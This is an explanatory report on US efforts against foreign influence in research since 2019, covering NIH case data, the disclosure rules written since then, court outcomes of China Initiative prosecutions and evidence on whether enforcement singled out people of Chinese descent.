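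JASON also concluded that the "scale and scope of the problem remain poorly defined", even though it had access to at least some classified files. It asked NSF to work with the intelligence agencies on an evidence-based account of the problem for universities.

JASON found that intelligence and law enforcement officials had sometimes interpreted ordinary academic sharing as theft, according to an excerpt published by the Federation of American Scientists. However, some of JASON's own members had seen foreign scholars in their research groups pass on sensitive information, and the group thought there were enough verified cases to justify concern. A laboratory head who emails unpublished data to a colleague in Shanghai may be collaborating or giving away a student's discovery, and an investigator who sees only the email could have trouble telling which.

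JASON recommended that NSF and universities presume that failing to disclose a job or conflict of interest is a breach of research integrity, and impose penalties similar to those for scientific misconduct. If a biologist left a Chinese grant off her application, she would face roughly the same process as for fabricating data, and no one would have to determine whether she was a spy.

The two reports differed most on secrecy. NSDD-189, a presidential directive from 1985, keeps basic research unrestricted as far as possible and relies on classification for anything the government needs to keep secret. The Senate staff wanted the administration to consider updating the directive and adding limited restrictions, while JASON wanted NSF to support it as it stood and warned against new intermediate categories of controlled research.

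JASON favored openness partly because America depends heavily on foreign researchers. Between 1995 and 2015, the number of full-time American graduate students in computer science rose from 8,627 to 12,539, while the number from abroad rose from 7,883 to 45,970. If new rules drove away a large share of foreign researchers, the United States could easily lose more research than it did to the shadow labs. JASON did not estimate either loss, so its case for openness also rests partly on judgment.

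JASON later reaffirmed its findings as "still entirely relevant" in slides published by COGR, an association of research universities. It also advised NSF on a planned program to fund studies of research security. *JASON Releases Report on NSF’s Pending Research on Research Security Program*, from the Consortium of Social Science Associations, reports that JASON wanted social scientists to play an important part. NSF's need for such a program suggests that many of its existing rules had little research behind them.

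### The NIH inquiries

NIH has published the best data on an American agency's search for undisclosed foreign ties. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIH received allegations about 721 scientists between 2017 and June 12, 2026, and contacted the scientist's institution in 273 of these cases.

NIH awards grants to institutions, so it generally does not discipline scientists directly. Instead, it writes to the university, which investigates and decides what to do about its employee. NIH's own staff started about half of the 273 cases after noticing discrepancies between grant documents and published material. A scientist might, for example, name a Chinese university as an employer in a journal article but leave it off a grant application. Such a scientist had broken a rule but had made little effort to hide the job.

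NIH found at least one "serious violation" in 236 cases, or 86%. This meant that the scientist had failed to disclose a grant, a talent award, a patent, company shares or another financial conflict of interest. An undisclosed affiliation does not count as serious by itself, and theft is not one of the categories of serious violation. Ten reviews had ended with no violation, and 26 were still open.

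In 122 cases the scientist resigned or lost their job, and in another 57 the institution kept them off NIH grants. NIH removed 214 scientists from peer review, which makes sense given the problem of leaked applications. The cases led to only three criminal convictions and three civil settlements. The government recovered, or reached agreements to recover, nearly $40 million from 55 cases, 49 of them without the Justice Department.

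The results depended a good deal on how a case began. The percentages below are shares of each row's cases.

| How the case began | Cases | Undisclosed talent award | Any serious violation | Resigned or lost job | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff noticed a discrepancy | 135 | 50 (37%) | 110 (81%) | 47 (35%) | 105 (78%) |
| Self-disclosure | 85 | 41 (48%) | 75 (88%) | 46 (54%) | 54 (64%) |
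| FBI referral | 53 | 49 (92%) | 51 (96%) | 29 (55%) | 43 (81%) |
| Total | 273 | 140 (51%) | 236 (86%) | 122 (45%) | 202 (74%) |

Nearly all the FBI referrals involved an undisclosed talent award, as one would expect if the bureau was passing on the names of suspected program members. Only about a third of the cases that NIH staff found involved one. NIH was investigating undisclosed foreign ties in general, and it had recorded no undisclosed talent award in almost half of all cases.

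About three quarters of the scientists had voluntarily identified themselves to NIH as Asian, and 19% as white. China was the country of concern in 243 of the 273 cases. Valdez and colleagues call the high share of Asian scientists unsurprising given China's recruiting efforts. Their explanation is plausible, but ruling out others would require knowing who belonged to the programs and whose files NIH checked. White scientists were more common among the self-disclosed cases, a fifth of which came from one institution, the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Lauer had told Portman in 2019 that some of the most egregious cases involved scientists who were not of Chinese descent.

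The 86% violation rate applies only to cases in which NIH already had a specific concern and contacted the institution, not to talent program members in general. NIH did not contact institutions about 448 of the 721 allegations, and it never randomly sampled program members or grantees. NIH supports more than 300,000 researchers and staff a year, so the 236 known violators over eight years amount to roughly less than one in a thousand. The real number is surely higher, since some people hid their ties more carefully.

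New cases have become rare. NIH contacted institutions about 158 scientists in 2018 and 2019, and about 115 in the six and a half years since. Valdez, Runko and colleagues (2025) counted 263 cases as of March 2025 in the previous edition of the summary, so NIH added only ten in the following 15 months. More than half of the cases since 2020 have come from self-disclosure, which suggests that universities now look for these problems themselves.

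The backlog took years to clear, so a scientist could wait a long time to learn the outcome. In mid-2024, 61 reviews, nearly a quarter of the total, were still open, according to JD Supra's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger* (2024).

### The rules since 2019

Before 2019, professors had little guidance on whether they could join a talent program. Senator Maggie Hassan noted at the hearing that no federal guidelines governed how universities and their researchers should deal with such programs. Agencies and Congress have since written several, and which ones apply depends mostly on who pays the scientist.

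| Rule | Whom it binds | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department order (2019) | Department employees and contractors, including national laboratory staff | No talent programs sponsored by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| NSF staff policy (2019) | NSF personnel | No foreign talent programs |
| NSPM-33 (2021) | Research agencies and, through them, grant applicants and large research institutions | Standard disclosures; security programs at large institutions |
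| CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | Research agency staff, senior researchers on federal grants, and their institutions | No foreign talent programs for agency staff; no malign ones for grant-funded researchers |
| White House guidelines (2024) | Research agencies | Common definitions for carrying out the 2022 law |

The Energy Department acted first among these agencies because it had the most direct control over its scientists. Contractors run most of the national laboratories, so the department wrote the order to cover contractor staff as well as its own. At the time of the hearing, the order did not cover university researchers on the department's grants. Fall said that the department was already looking beyond talent programs, whose names and features change. It had drawn up a chart of sensitive technologies and risky countries to help laboratories decide whom to work with. This approach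 can also cover scientists whose work would be useful to a foreign army but who hold no title in a talent program.

In January 2021, in the last week of his first term, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33). It required research agencies to standardize what applicants must disclose, including foreign jobs, outside funding and membership in talent programs. Some disclosure duties also apply to agency program officers and peer reviewers. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding must run a research security program covering areas such as cybersecurity and foreign travel. Because a presidential memorandum directs agencies, it affects professors only through the terms of their grants.

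Congress put the ban on malign programs into law with the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The ban went further than the Senate staff's recommendation, which relied on disclosure. It did not go as far as Portman had implied in his questions at the hearing, since it left other programs open to grant-funded researchers. A researcher's institution must certify that it has told her about the rules. Congress also required agencies to carry out these policies without targeting or stigmatizing people because of their race, ethnicity or national origin.

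The White House guidelines of February 2024 gave the agencies common definitions, and the law required them to adopt a policy on malign programs by that August. NSF began excluding current members of malign programs from senior roles on new grants in May 2024. Since October 2025 it has also required senior researchers to complete research security training within the year before they apply. NIH adopted the government's common disclosure forms in January 2026, more than six years after Lauer told the Senate that he was working with NSF to standardize them.

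These talent-program rules do not apply to an engineer at a private company who does no federally funded research. However, her employment contract may forbid her from accepting a Chinese talent award, and she is still subject to trade secret and export control laws.

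## What the China Initiative's prosecutions proved in court

Under the China Initiative, prosecutors had to prove dozens of suspicions about China beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than an agency must meet to remove a scientist from a grant.

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on November 1, 2018, and announced an indictment for economic espionage the same day. Prosecutors accused Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, and UMC, a Taiwanese one, of taking memory-chip designs from the American company Micron. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to trade secret theft, a lesser charge, and paid a $60 million fine. In February 2024, two years after the Justice Department ended the initiative, a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Fujian Jinhua.

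The Department of Justice's fact sheet on the initiative lists ten goals, and trade secret theft comes first. The department also wanted to scrutinize foreign investment, protect telecommunications supply chains, pursue bribery by Chinese companies that compete with American ones, and get China to respond better to requests for legal help. John Demers, who ran the department's national security division, led the work with a group of senior officials that included Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in Massachusetts. Lelling's office later charged two of the best-known professors prosecuted under the initiative.

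One of the department's ten goals was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors" in laboratories and universities who were "being coopted into transferring technology contrary to U.S. interests". The fact sheet does not mention grant applications or talent programs. No law forbids transferring technology contrary to U.S. interests as such, so prosecutors who took up this goal usually charged academics under the laws on fraud and false statements.

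### How many people were convicted

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so the most useful count comes from journalists at MIT Technology Review, who published a database of 77 cases against 148 people in December 2021. Only 19 cases involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law on trade secret theft, and only eight of those included a charge of economic espionage. Another 23 were research-integrity cases, at least 14 of which began with suspicions about links to talent programs. The rest included hacking and illegal export cases.

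Forty of the 148 people (27%) had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. This figure makes the initiative look worse than it was, because it counts people whose cases were still open. The law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice Year-End Update Shows “China Initiative” Prosecutions Are Alive* (2021) quotes the journalists' finding that 95 people still faced charges, and that 71 of those were in unknown locations or could not be extradited. A prosecutor who indicts a hacker in Chengdu rarely expects a trial. The indictment cannot produce a conviction, but it may still be worthwhile because it makes the accusation public and makes travel unsafe for the hacker.

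Of the 53 people whose cases had finished, 75% were convicted. That is still low for federal prosecutors, since about nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty. Another 24 people were awaiting an outcome, and 71 were fugitives. Leaving out the fugitives, the final conviction rate could have ranged from 52%, if all 24 went free, to 83%, if all were convicted.

Even the 75% figure overstates prosecutors' success, because a conviction often did not confirm what they had first alleged. The journalists found that many guilty pleas, including UMC's, were to lesser charges than the original ones.

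In late 2021, the Justice Department removed cases from its online list of China Initiative prosecutions without explanation. According to APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, at least seven of the removed cases had ended in dismissal or acquittal. A success rate calculated from the edited list would therefore have been too high. APA Justice, which campaigns for Asian American scientists, counted 24 cases against academics and government scientists, nine of which had failed. Prosecutors have since lost two more prominent cases, against Gang Chen and Franklin Tao, and won several others, including the one against Charles Lieber.

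### What the rules required: Anming Hu and Gang Chen

Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first professor to stand trial under the initiative. An FBI agent, Kujtim Sadiku, opened the investigation after receiving information that Hu belonged to the Thousand Talents Plan. Hu denied it in an April 2018 interview, and Sadiku believed him. In the same interview, Hu mentioned that he had grants from NASA. Sadiku knew little about NASA grants and had to read up on them, but he kept investigating. In February 2020, prosecutors charged Hu with three counts of wire fraud and three of causing false statements.

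Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from funding projects that collaborate "bilaterally in any way with China or a Chinese-owned company". Hu also had a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. Prosecutors argued that by hiding it he had tricked his American university into wrongly certifying that his NASA projects complied with the ban.

Prosecutors had some good evidence of concealment. Hu's Beijing contract required at least two months' work a year at about 30,000 yuan ($4,700) a month. He answered "no" to questions about outside employment on six university forms and left the Beijing job off his tenure application, although a copy of his CV on his computer listed it. A NASA-funded scientist had also told him by email that their joint proposal could not include collaboration with Chinese institutes.

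But Hu had not thoroughly hidden his ties to China. Papers he reported to the university named both of his affiliations, and for a NASA proposal he submitted a letter about a long collaboration with a Chinese laboratory. It was also debatable whether he had to report the job, because the university's policy gave payments above $10,000 as an example of a conflict of interest, and two months at the contract rate came to about $9,400.

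The jury in Anming Hu's trial could not agree on a verdict in June 2021. Two jurors were unconvinced that Hu had acted inappropriately, according to the American Institute of Physics, which covers science policy. That September, Judge Thomas Varlan of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee acquitted him on all six counts. In his ruling, *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (2021), Varlan gave two reasons for rejecting the fraud charges.

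Varlan's first reason was that NASA had got the research it paid for. An investigator from the office of NASA's inspector general testified that the agency was satisfied with the work and that Hu had not stolen money from it. NASA even let one of the projects go ahead after the investigator became involved. Varlan accepted that officials might have refused the grants, or at least reviewed them more carefully, had they known about Hu's Beijing affiliation. But he reasoned that lying to get a deal is not fraud unless the liar means to harm the other side.

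The Supreme Court has since removed most of the support for this reasoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) lists the appeals court that covers Tennessee among those that had required an intent to cause economic loss. In *Kousisis* the justices unanimously upheld the convictions of a contractor who had done satisfactory painting work but lied about his suppliers. A prosecutor bringing Hu's case today could argue that NASA paid because of a lie and that the quality of the research is irrelevant. The lie would still have to be material, and the justices did not decide whether that means it would matter to a reasonable person or must concern something essential to the bargain.

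Varlan also found that prosecutors had not shown that Hu knew the ban applied to someone in his position, which would have been enough on its own to acquit him. In 2015 NASA had issued guidance that treated Chinese universities as Chinese companies, but no evidence showed that Hu had ever seen it, and his grant contracts did not mention universities. The University of Tennessee had told him that it understood the rule not to apply to faculty, staff or students. A clearer warning about researchers affiliated with Chinese universities appeared in a training session in March 2019, after he had made his proposals.

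The prosecutors' best evidence was the emails about the joint proposal. Varlan agreed that a jury could infer from them that Hu knew he must not use Chinese partners in the NASA research itself, but no one had shown that he did so. The evidence was too weak to show he also knew that simply holding the Beijing job ruled him out. The false statement charges failed for the same reason. The disputed statements were certifications on invoices that university staff had signed in good faith, so Hu could be guilty only if he knew the certifications were wrong.

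The case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, failed before trial. When the Department of Justice announced the indictment in January 2021, it alleged that he had received about $29 million in foreign funding since 2013, including $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. Prosecutors also alleged that he had joined at least two Chinese talent programs, advised the Chinese government, and failed to tell the Energy Department about his ties when he applied for a grant in 2017.

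MIT supported the Shenzhen collaboration, according to Fox Business' *US dismisses criminal charges against MIT professor accused of hiding China ties*, a Wall Street Journal report. Some of the posts Chen had supposedly hidden were unpaid or came through MIT. Most damaging to the case, an Energy Department official told prosecutors that the agency did not think Chen had to disclose the posts at the time and that it would probably have funded him anyway. Chen's lawyer denied that Chen had ever belonged to a Chinese talent program.

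Rachael Rollins, who had just become the US attorney in Boston, dropped the case on January 20, 2022. Her *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins on the Dismissal* (2022) cited new information about whether the alleged omissions were material to the grant review. It is hard to see why investigators got this information only a year after the arrest. An omission can be a crime only if the applicant had a duty to disclose the information, and the Energy Department was the obvious agency to ask what its form required.

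### Whether the lie mattered: Franklin Tao

Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, concealed much more than Chen was alleged to have concealed. His case began when a visiting scholar, angry about credit for a paper, demanded $300,000 and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy". When he ignored her, she sent an anonymous tip, then impersonated other people to make further accusations. The FBI found no evidence of espionage, but it did find that he might have a second job.

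In 2017 Tao applied to the Changjiang Scholar program, a prestigious talent recruitment program run by China's education ministry. He won a place, and Fuzhou University offered him a five-year, full-time professorship. He asked a colleague in Kansas whether a professor could split his time between two universities, but said the other one was in Germany. He later arranged a semester free of teaching, supposedly for research, and was in China for most of the time between December 2018 and his arrest in August 2019. Judge Julie Robinson's 2022 opinion in *United States of America v. Feng Tao* describes him preparing to build a laboratory there and recruiting students without his employer's knowledge.

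Prosecutors eventually brought ten charges and lost all of them.

| Stage | Fraud and false-statement counts still standing |
|---|---|
| Indictment | 10 |
| Prosecutors drop two before trial | 8 |
| Jury acquits on four (April 2022) | 4 |
| Trial judge acquits on three fraud counts (September 2022) | 1 |
| Appeals court reverses the last (July 2024) | 0 |

Robinson found that Tao had been deceptive but had not committed fraud. The Lawrence Times' *Judge throws out the most serious convictions against Chinese professor at University* (2022) quotes her as saying there was no evidence that he had "obtained money or property" through the alleged scheme. Prosecutors appealed and then withdrew the appeal. *Kousisis* would probably have helped them less here than in Hu's case, at least over the grants, because Tao's university had submitted its last funding proposal before he became a Changjiang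 Scholar.

The one remaining conviction concerned a form on which Tao was supposed to disclose outside jobs and financial interests to the University of Kansas. He left that part blank in September 2018. Robinson sentenced him to time served and two years of supervision. On appeal, Judge Moritz (2024), in *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, assumed the form was false and asked whether the falsehood could have influenced a federal agency. She wrote that a court answering this question must first identify the decision the agency was trying to make.

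Prosecutors pointed to two grants, one from NSF and one from the Energy Department. Both agencies had already awarded the money by the time Tao filled in the form, and the university never applied for more on his behalf, so there was no funding decision left for a false statement to influence. The prosecutors also argued that the form mattered because NSF relies on universities to manage conflicts of interest. But NSF's conflict policy covered only certain financial interests above $10,000, and the government did not prove that Tao had such an interest or that he and Fuzhou had finalized a contract.

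Finally, prosecutors argued that both agencies had suspended Tao's grants when the truth came out. Moritz answered that this "borders on misrepresentation", because the agencies had acted shortly after the indictment. Suspending the grants in response to a criminal charge could not show that the lie itself was important.

Judge Mary Briscoe dissented. She thought a second professorship was plainly relevant to agencies that were then paying for Tao's research, and that the law did not require a pending application. She has a common-sense point, since an agency would want to know that a scientist it is funding has moved to Fujian. Moritz replied that the government had shown no rule requiring the university to pass on that information once the grants had started.

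Newer rules partly close this gap. When a scientist has to certify each year that she belongs to no malign talent program, she is making a statement meant for the agency while the grant is running. If she lies, prosecutors will find materiality much easier to prove than they did with a box left blank on a university form.

Tao lost his job after his arrest and conviction, and sued the university in 2025. A judge ruled in January 2026 that the university must face his discrimination claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kansas Professor Advances Claims Over 'China Initiative' Ouster* (2026). KMUW (2026), a Kansas public radio station, reported that he filed a second suit that July, alleging that the university took the anonymous tip to the Justice Department and helped build the case against him.

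### Five visa cases

In the summer of 2020, the FBI arrested several Chinese researchers and accused them of hiding ties to China's military when they applied for US visas. They included Juan Tang, a cancer researcher at the University of California, Davis; Chen Song, who studied neurology at Stanford; Xin Wang, who worked at the University of California, San Francisco; Kaikai Zhao, who studied machine learning and artificial intelligence at Indiana University; and Lei Guan, a visiting researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. Prosecutors charged some of them with other offenses, such as destroying evidence.

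The visa form asked whether the applicant had ever served in the military. The answer was not always clear, because China's armed forces run universities and hospitals with many civilian staff, some of whom wear uniforms. Someone who had treated patients in such a hospital for ten years might honestly answer "no", and a court would have to decide what she understood by "served". In 2021 defense lawyers obtained a draft report in which FBI analysts doubted whether the question was clear enough for such people.

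The Justice Department dropped all five cases in July 2021, days before Tang's trial, citing only "recent developments". Officials told reporters that the defendants had already spent about as long in jail or under restrictions as a conviction would have brought. The dismissals did not settle whether the researchers had been sent to collect technology. The charges did not require prosecutors to prove that, and prosecutors did not try to prove it.

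### Convictions for lying

Prosecutors did much better when a scientist had lied when asked directly. Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist with the lucrative Wuhan contract, told Defense Department investigators in 2018 that no one had ever asked him to join the Thousand Talents Plan. He also misled Harvard, which then gave NIH false information. In December 2021 a Boston jury convicted him on all six counts: two of false statements, two of filing false tax returns and two of failing to report a Chinese bank account.

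Lieber's *Motion for a Judgment of Acquittal* (2022) asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The judge refused. In April 2023 she sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of house arrest and a $50,000 fine, and ordered him to repay $33,600 in tax. Lieber was seriously ill with lymphoma, and prosecutors had asked for only 90 days in prison. In 2025 he openly took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

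Lieber's conviction stood, while Tao's was overturned, because Lieber had lied to officials about the very thing they were investigating. Prosecutors did not have to connect a form left blank at a university office to a funding decision, as they did in Tao's case. Lieber's tax offenses were even simpler to prove because they did not depend on grant rules.

Turab Lookman worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. He applied to the Thousand Talents Plan and was accepted, then denied it to a counterintelligence officer at the laboratory. In January 2020 he pleaded guilty to one count of making a false statement. A judge fined him $75,000 and gave him five years' probation, during which he could not leave New Mexico.

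A talent program looks more dangerous in this case than in any other here, because a scientist at a weapons laboratory might know secrets that a foreign government would value highly. The charges did not accuse him of passing on any. His sentence, which spared him prison, fits someone who had lied about a job. A court that believed he had sold weapons research would very likely have imprisoned him.

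Several less famous scientists were also convicted:

- Song Guo Zheng, an immunologist at Ohio State University, admitted to false statements about his Chinese ties in connection with about $4.1 million in NIH grants. He got 37 months in prison and had to repay some $3.8 million, mostly to NIH.
- Meyya Meyyappan, a senior NASA scientist, lied to investigators about his Thousand Talents membership and other foreign posts. He spent 30 days in prison.
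- Simon Ang, an engineer at the University of Arkansas, lied to an FBI agent about patents in China. He originally faced dozens of wire fraud counts, but pleaded guilty to a single false statement and received a year and a day.
- Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern Illinois University, beat charges that he had cheated NSF. A jury convicted him of tax offenses and of failing to report a Chinese bank account, and he got a year's probation.

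Song Guo Zheng's punishment shows that a court could treat hidden Chinese funding as a serious crime. Most of the others received punishments closer to those for an ordinary lie or a tax offense. Prosecutors also had an advantage unrelated to China, because a frightened scientist who denies everything to an FBI agent may commit a clearer crime in that interview than any he committed on his grant forms. Hu, however, told the agent about his NASA grants, so prosecutors had to rely on the forms.

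### Convictions for stealing trade secrets

The best evidence that talent programs can lead to theft comes from cases involving private companies. Xiaorong You, a chemist, worked for Coca-Cola and then for Eastman Chemical in Tennessee. She had access to formulas for coating the inside of drink cans without the chemical BPA. She took the formulas, which several companies had spent about $120 million developing, and planned to make the coatings in China with a local partner. She applied to the Thousand Talents Plan as part of this venture, which received Chinese government money.

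In April 2021 a jury convicted Xiaorong You of economic espionage, possession of stolen trade secrets, wire fraud and two conspiracies. She received 14 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2023 but sent the case back for a new sentence because of how the trial judge had calculated the loss she intended to cause.

Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric in New York State, was a Thousand Talents recruit with business interests in China. He took files about the seals that stop gas or steam from leaking inside the company's turbines. In 2018 he hid encrypted files in the code of a picture of a sunset and emailed it to himself. A jury convicted him in March 2022 of conspiring to commit economic espionage, but not of economic espionage itself. He received two years in prison and a $7,500 fine, and the Second Circuit upheld the conviction in 2024.

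Hongjin Tan worked on battery materials for the oil company Phillips 66 in Oklahoma. He had applied to the Thousand Talents Plan and had a job offer from a company in China. Shortly before resigning in December 2018, he copied hundreds of Phillips 66 files, including some about a product the company valued at more than $1 billion. He pleaded guilty to trade secret offenses, received two years in prison and had to pay $150,000 in restitution. Prosecutors did not charge him with economic espionage, so they never had to show that he meant to help the Chinese government.

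In You's case, the talent application helped link the theft to a foreign government as well as providing a motive. Prosecutors must prove that link to establish economic espionage. Most thieves do not put it in writing, but someone who asks a state program to fund her new factory may. A talent application is therefore quite valuable evidence once there is separate proof of a theft.

The sentences also varied widely. You's original sentence was seven times as long as Zheng's or Tan's, although Tan's files were said to be worth the most. That value was the company's estimate of what a whole product was worth, not what it lost when Tan copied the files.

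### The prosecutors' defense

The Justice Department argued that scientists who hid their work in China were deliberately exploiting their employers and funders, as Will Thomas of the American Institute of Physics reported. On this view, concealment does harm even if no one steals anything, because an agency that does not know about a grantee's second laboratory cannot tell whether it is paying for the same work twice or whether the grantee has time to do the research. Critics replied that many defendants had no bad intent and had at worst broken minor administrative rules.

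Deterrence was a large part of the prosecutors' rationale. If a few professors are tried for hiding Chinese jobs, others will probably disclose theirs, and universities can then decide which are acceptable. Demers said in December 2020 that more than 1,000 researchers with ties to the Chinese military had left the United States after that summer's arrests and FBI interviews. If that is right, five visa cases had a large effect even though they failed. But he did not publish a list, and people who left during a pandemic and a diplomatic crisis may have had other reasons.

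Deterrence works well only when people can tell what is forbidden. A biologist who reads about Hu might disclose a part-time job, or she might turn down a legal invitation because she doesn't know what is allowed. Lelling came to share some of this concern. In December 2021, after leaving office, he wrote that the initiative had partly lost its focus and that the department should shut down parts of it to avoid needlessly scaring people away from collaboration.

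The department had better grounds for saying that secret transfers are hard to prove. Phillips 66 knew which files were confidential and could check what Tan had copied. University laboratories keep few such records, and a professor can pass on an unpublished method in conversation. Lies are easier to prove. In July 2026 a judge sentenced John Harold Rogers, a former Federal Reserve adviser, to three years in prison for lying to investigators who were looking into whether he had shared confidential data with Chinese operatives, according to the South China Morning Post's report *Ex-US Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison* (2026).

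Because theft is hard to prove, the lack of theft convictions among professors does not show that none of them stole anything. But that difficulty is not evidence that any of them did. The FBI initially suspected both Hu and Tao of espionage and investigated them for a long time. Its suspicions of Hu proved unfounded, and it found no evidence of espionage by Tao. These findings count in both men's favor, and it would be unfair to treat them as a sign that the men had hidden the evidence well.

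### Where the outcomes fall on the legal ladder

The table lists the defendants by offense, starting with the offense closest to spying. The last column includes acquittals, reversals and charges that prosecutors dropped, sometimes as part of a plea deal.

| Offense | Proved against | Charged but not proved against |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage, including conspiracy | You, Xiaoqing Zheng | Fujian Jinhua, UMC |
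| Trade secret offenses | You, Tan, UMC | Xiaoqing Zheng |
| Wire fraud | You | Hu, Chen, Tao, Ang, Xiao |
| False statements | Lieber, Lookman, Song Guo Zheng, Meyyappan, Ang | Hu, Tao, Xiao |
| Tax and foreign-account offenses | Lieber, Xiao | Chen |
| Visa fraud | None | Tang, Song, Wang, Zhao, Guan |

Every defendant in the first two rows was a company or worked for one. The university and government scientists are all in the lower rows, and prosecutors did not win a lasting wire fraud conviction against any of them. That charge was the closest they came to alleging that a professor had taken something, in this case a salary or grant obtained by deceit.

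Of the people in the top rows, Xiaoqing Zheng was a talent program recruit, while You and Tan had applied to join one. Fujian Jinhua and UMC were chipmakers and did not need a talent program to know that Micron's designs were valuable. The initiative also included cases against Chinese intelligence officers, such as Xu Yanjun, who sought out engineers with access to company secrets.

Some of the scientists who went free had still done something wrong. Tao misled his university about where he was working, which would have given any employer good reason to discipline him. His conduct belongs on the ladder with breaches of disclosure rules. Hu's probably does too, though his university had given him bad advice about NASA's rule and later reinstated him. Chen's conduct may not belong on the ladder at all, because the agency he was accused of deceiving did not think he had been required to give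 it the information.

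## Whether enforcement singled out people of Chinese descent

Of the 148 people in MIT Technology Review's database of China Initiative cases, 130 (88%) were of Chinese heritage. Civil rights groups called this racial profiling, and the Justice Department denied it. "Singling out" can mean at least three things, so the two sides were often arguing about different questions.

Singling out can mean targeting, where investigators decide whom to look at because of ancestry. The best proof would come from inside the FBI, such as an instruction to agents, or files showing that they pursued a Chinese American professor over an undisclosed job and ignored a white colleague with the same kind of job. It can also mean unequal effects, where a program aimed at China does more harm to innocent people of Chinese descent than to others in similar work, regardless of intent. Proving that would require comparing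 how often innocent people in each group were searched, were arrested or lost their jobs. Or it can mean weaker evidence, where prosecutors charge people of Chinese descent on evidence they would consider too weak to charge anyone else. Proving this would require the evidence prosecutors had when they filed charges. Outsiders rarely have that, so researchers look at how often the charges held up.

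Any of these can be true without the others. An unprejudiced prosecutor with orders to bring China cases could still affect people of Chinese descent far more than others. If an agent picked suspects by surname but referred only the strongest cases to prosecutors, conviction rates would look fair.

### What to compare the 88% with

The economists Fang and Li (2021) point out in *Red Scare?* that Chinese Americans are about 1.5% of the US population. But the general population is a poor comparison, because few Americans are in a position to conceal a Chinese professorship or sell a trade secret. The initiative looked for people with ties to China, who are disproportionately of Chinese descent.

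A better comparison for the professors would be all federally funded scientists who hid a Chinese post. If 88% of those scientists had Chinese heritage, an even-handed program would have produced about the same figure, but if only half did, the 88% would be hard to explain without bias. There is no reliable count of such scientists. About three quarters of the scientists in the National Institutes of Health's foreign-interference cases identified as Asian, but some of those cases came from the FBI, so any bias in the bureau's search would have affected that figure too.

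Fugitives abroad account for only part of the high share of defendants of Chinese heritage. A high share is expected among hackers in China who work for its government. But even if all 71 fugitives in the database were of Chinese heritage, at least 59 of the other 77 defendants (77%) were too.

The way the department ran the program could also have produced unequal effects without any prejudice. John Demers, who led it, wanted each of the country's 94 federal prosecutors' districts to bring cases, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *The China Initiative* (2024), a campaign document. In a commentary published with a study of spying prosecutions, Carol Lam, a former US attorney in San Diego, wrote that prosecutors normally have more potential cases than they can handle and choose the strongest, but an initiative creates an expectation of results and sends people to look for cases.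 After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, she wrote, task forces that were supposed to pursue large bank frauds padded their statistics with small thefts by bank tellers. Similarly, prosecutors in a district without any Chinese spies might have charged a professor over an incomplete form.

The China Initiative's own list included some cases that did not belong there, such as that of a man who had financed a turtle-smuggling ring. In internal emails from November 2021, later released by the Department of Justice, a press officer wrote that the case had nothing to do with the Chinese government and should come off the list. Someone had apparently added it because the man was Chinese. That was probably carelessness, but of the kind critics feared, because it presented a Chinese smuggler as an example of a Chinese national security threat.

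### Andrew Kim's studies

Trade secret prosecutions allow a fairer comparison than the China Initiative's own cases, because many of the defendants were accused of stealing for American companies. The lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim has studied these prosecutions twice. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim 2018) covers cases under the Economic Espionage Act up to mid-2015. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim 2021), which he produced with the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, extends the period to 2020.

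Kim searched PACER, the federal courts' online records system, for charges under the act. He did not draw his sample from press releases because prosecutors choose which cases to publicize. His 2021 results support that decision, since the department had issued press releases about 83% of defendants with Chinese names and 51% of those with Western names.

Court records rarely mention race, so Kim inferred it from full names. His "Western" group includes Hispanic and Eastern European names. He looked up ambiguous names, such as Lee and Park, on Google and Facebook, and a second person checked his coding.

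| | 2018 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 136 | 190 |
| Defendants | 187 | 276 |
| "Possibly innocent", Western names | 11% | 11% |
| "Possibly innocent", Chinese names | 21% | 25% |
| Average sentence, Western names | 11 months | 12 months |
| Average sentence, Chinese names | 25 months | 27 months |
| No prison after conviction, Western names | 48% | 49% |
| No prison after conviction, Chinese names | 21% | 20% |

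"Possibly innocent" defendants are those who were acquitted, those who had every charge dropped by prosecutors, and those convicted only of a false statement or a similar offense that arose from the investigation itself. Kim reasoned that people in the last group might have committed no crime if agents had never questioned them.

Judges denied bail to about 8% of defendants with Chinese names and under 2% of those with Western names. Most defendants with Western names received a written summons to court, while most with Chinese names were arrested. The share of defendants who were of Chinese descent also rose, from 16% of those charged before 2009 to a majority afterward.

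That rise is weak evidence of targeting. Chinese companies may have stolen more as China's industries grew, or the Obama administration may have looked harder for thefts that benefited China. Kim describes a feedback loop that can make these explanations hard to tell apart. Suppose employees of two backgrounds steal at the same rate, but the FBI assigns three quarters of its agents to investigate one group. About three quarters of the thieves it catches will come from that group, and the arrests will then seem to justify the assignment.

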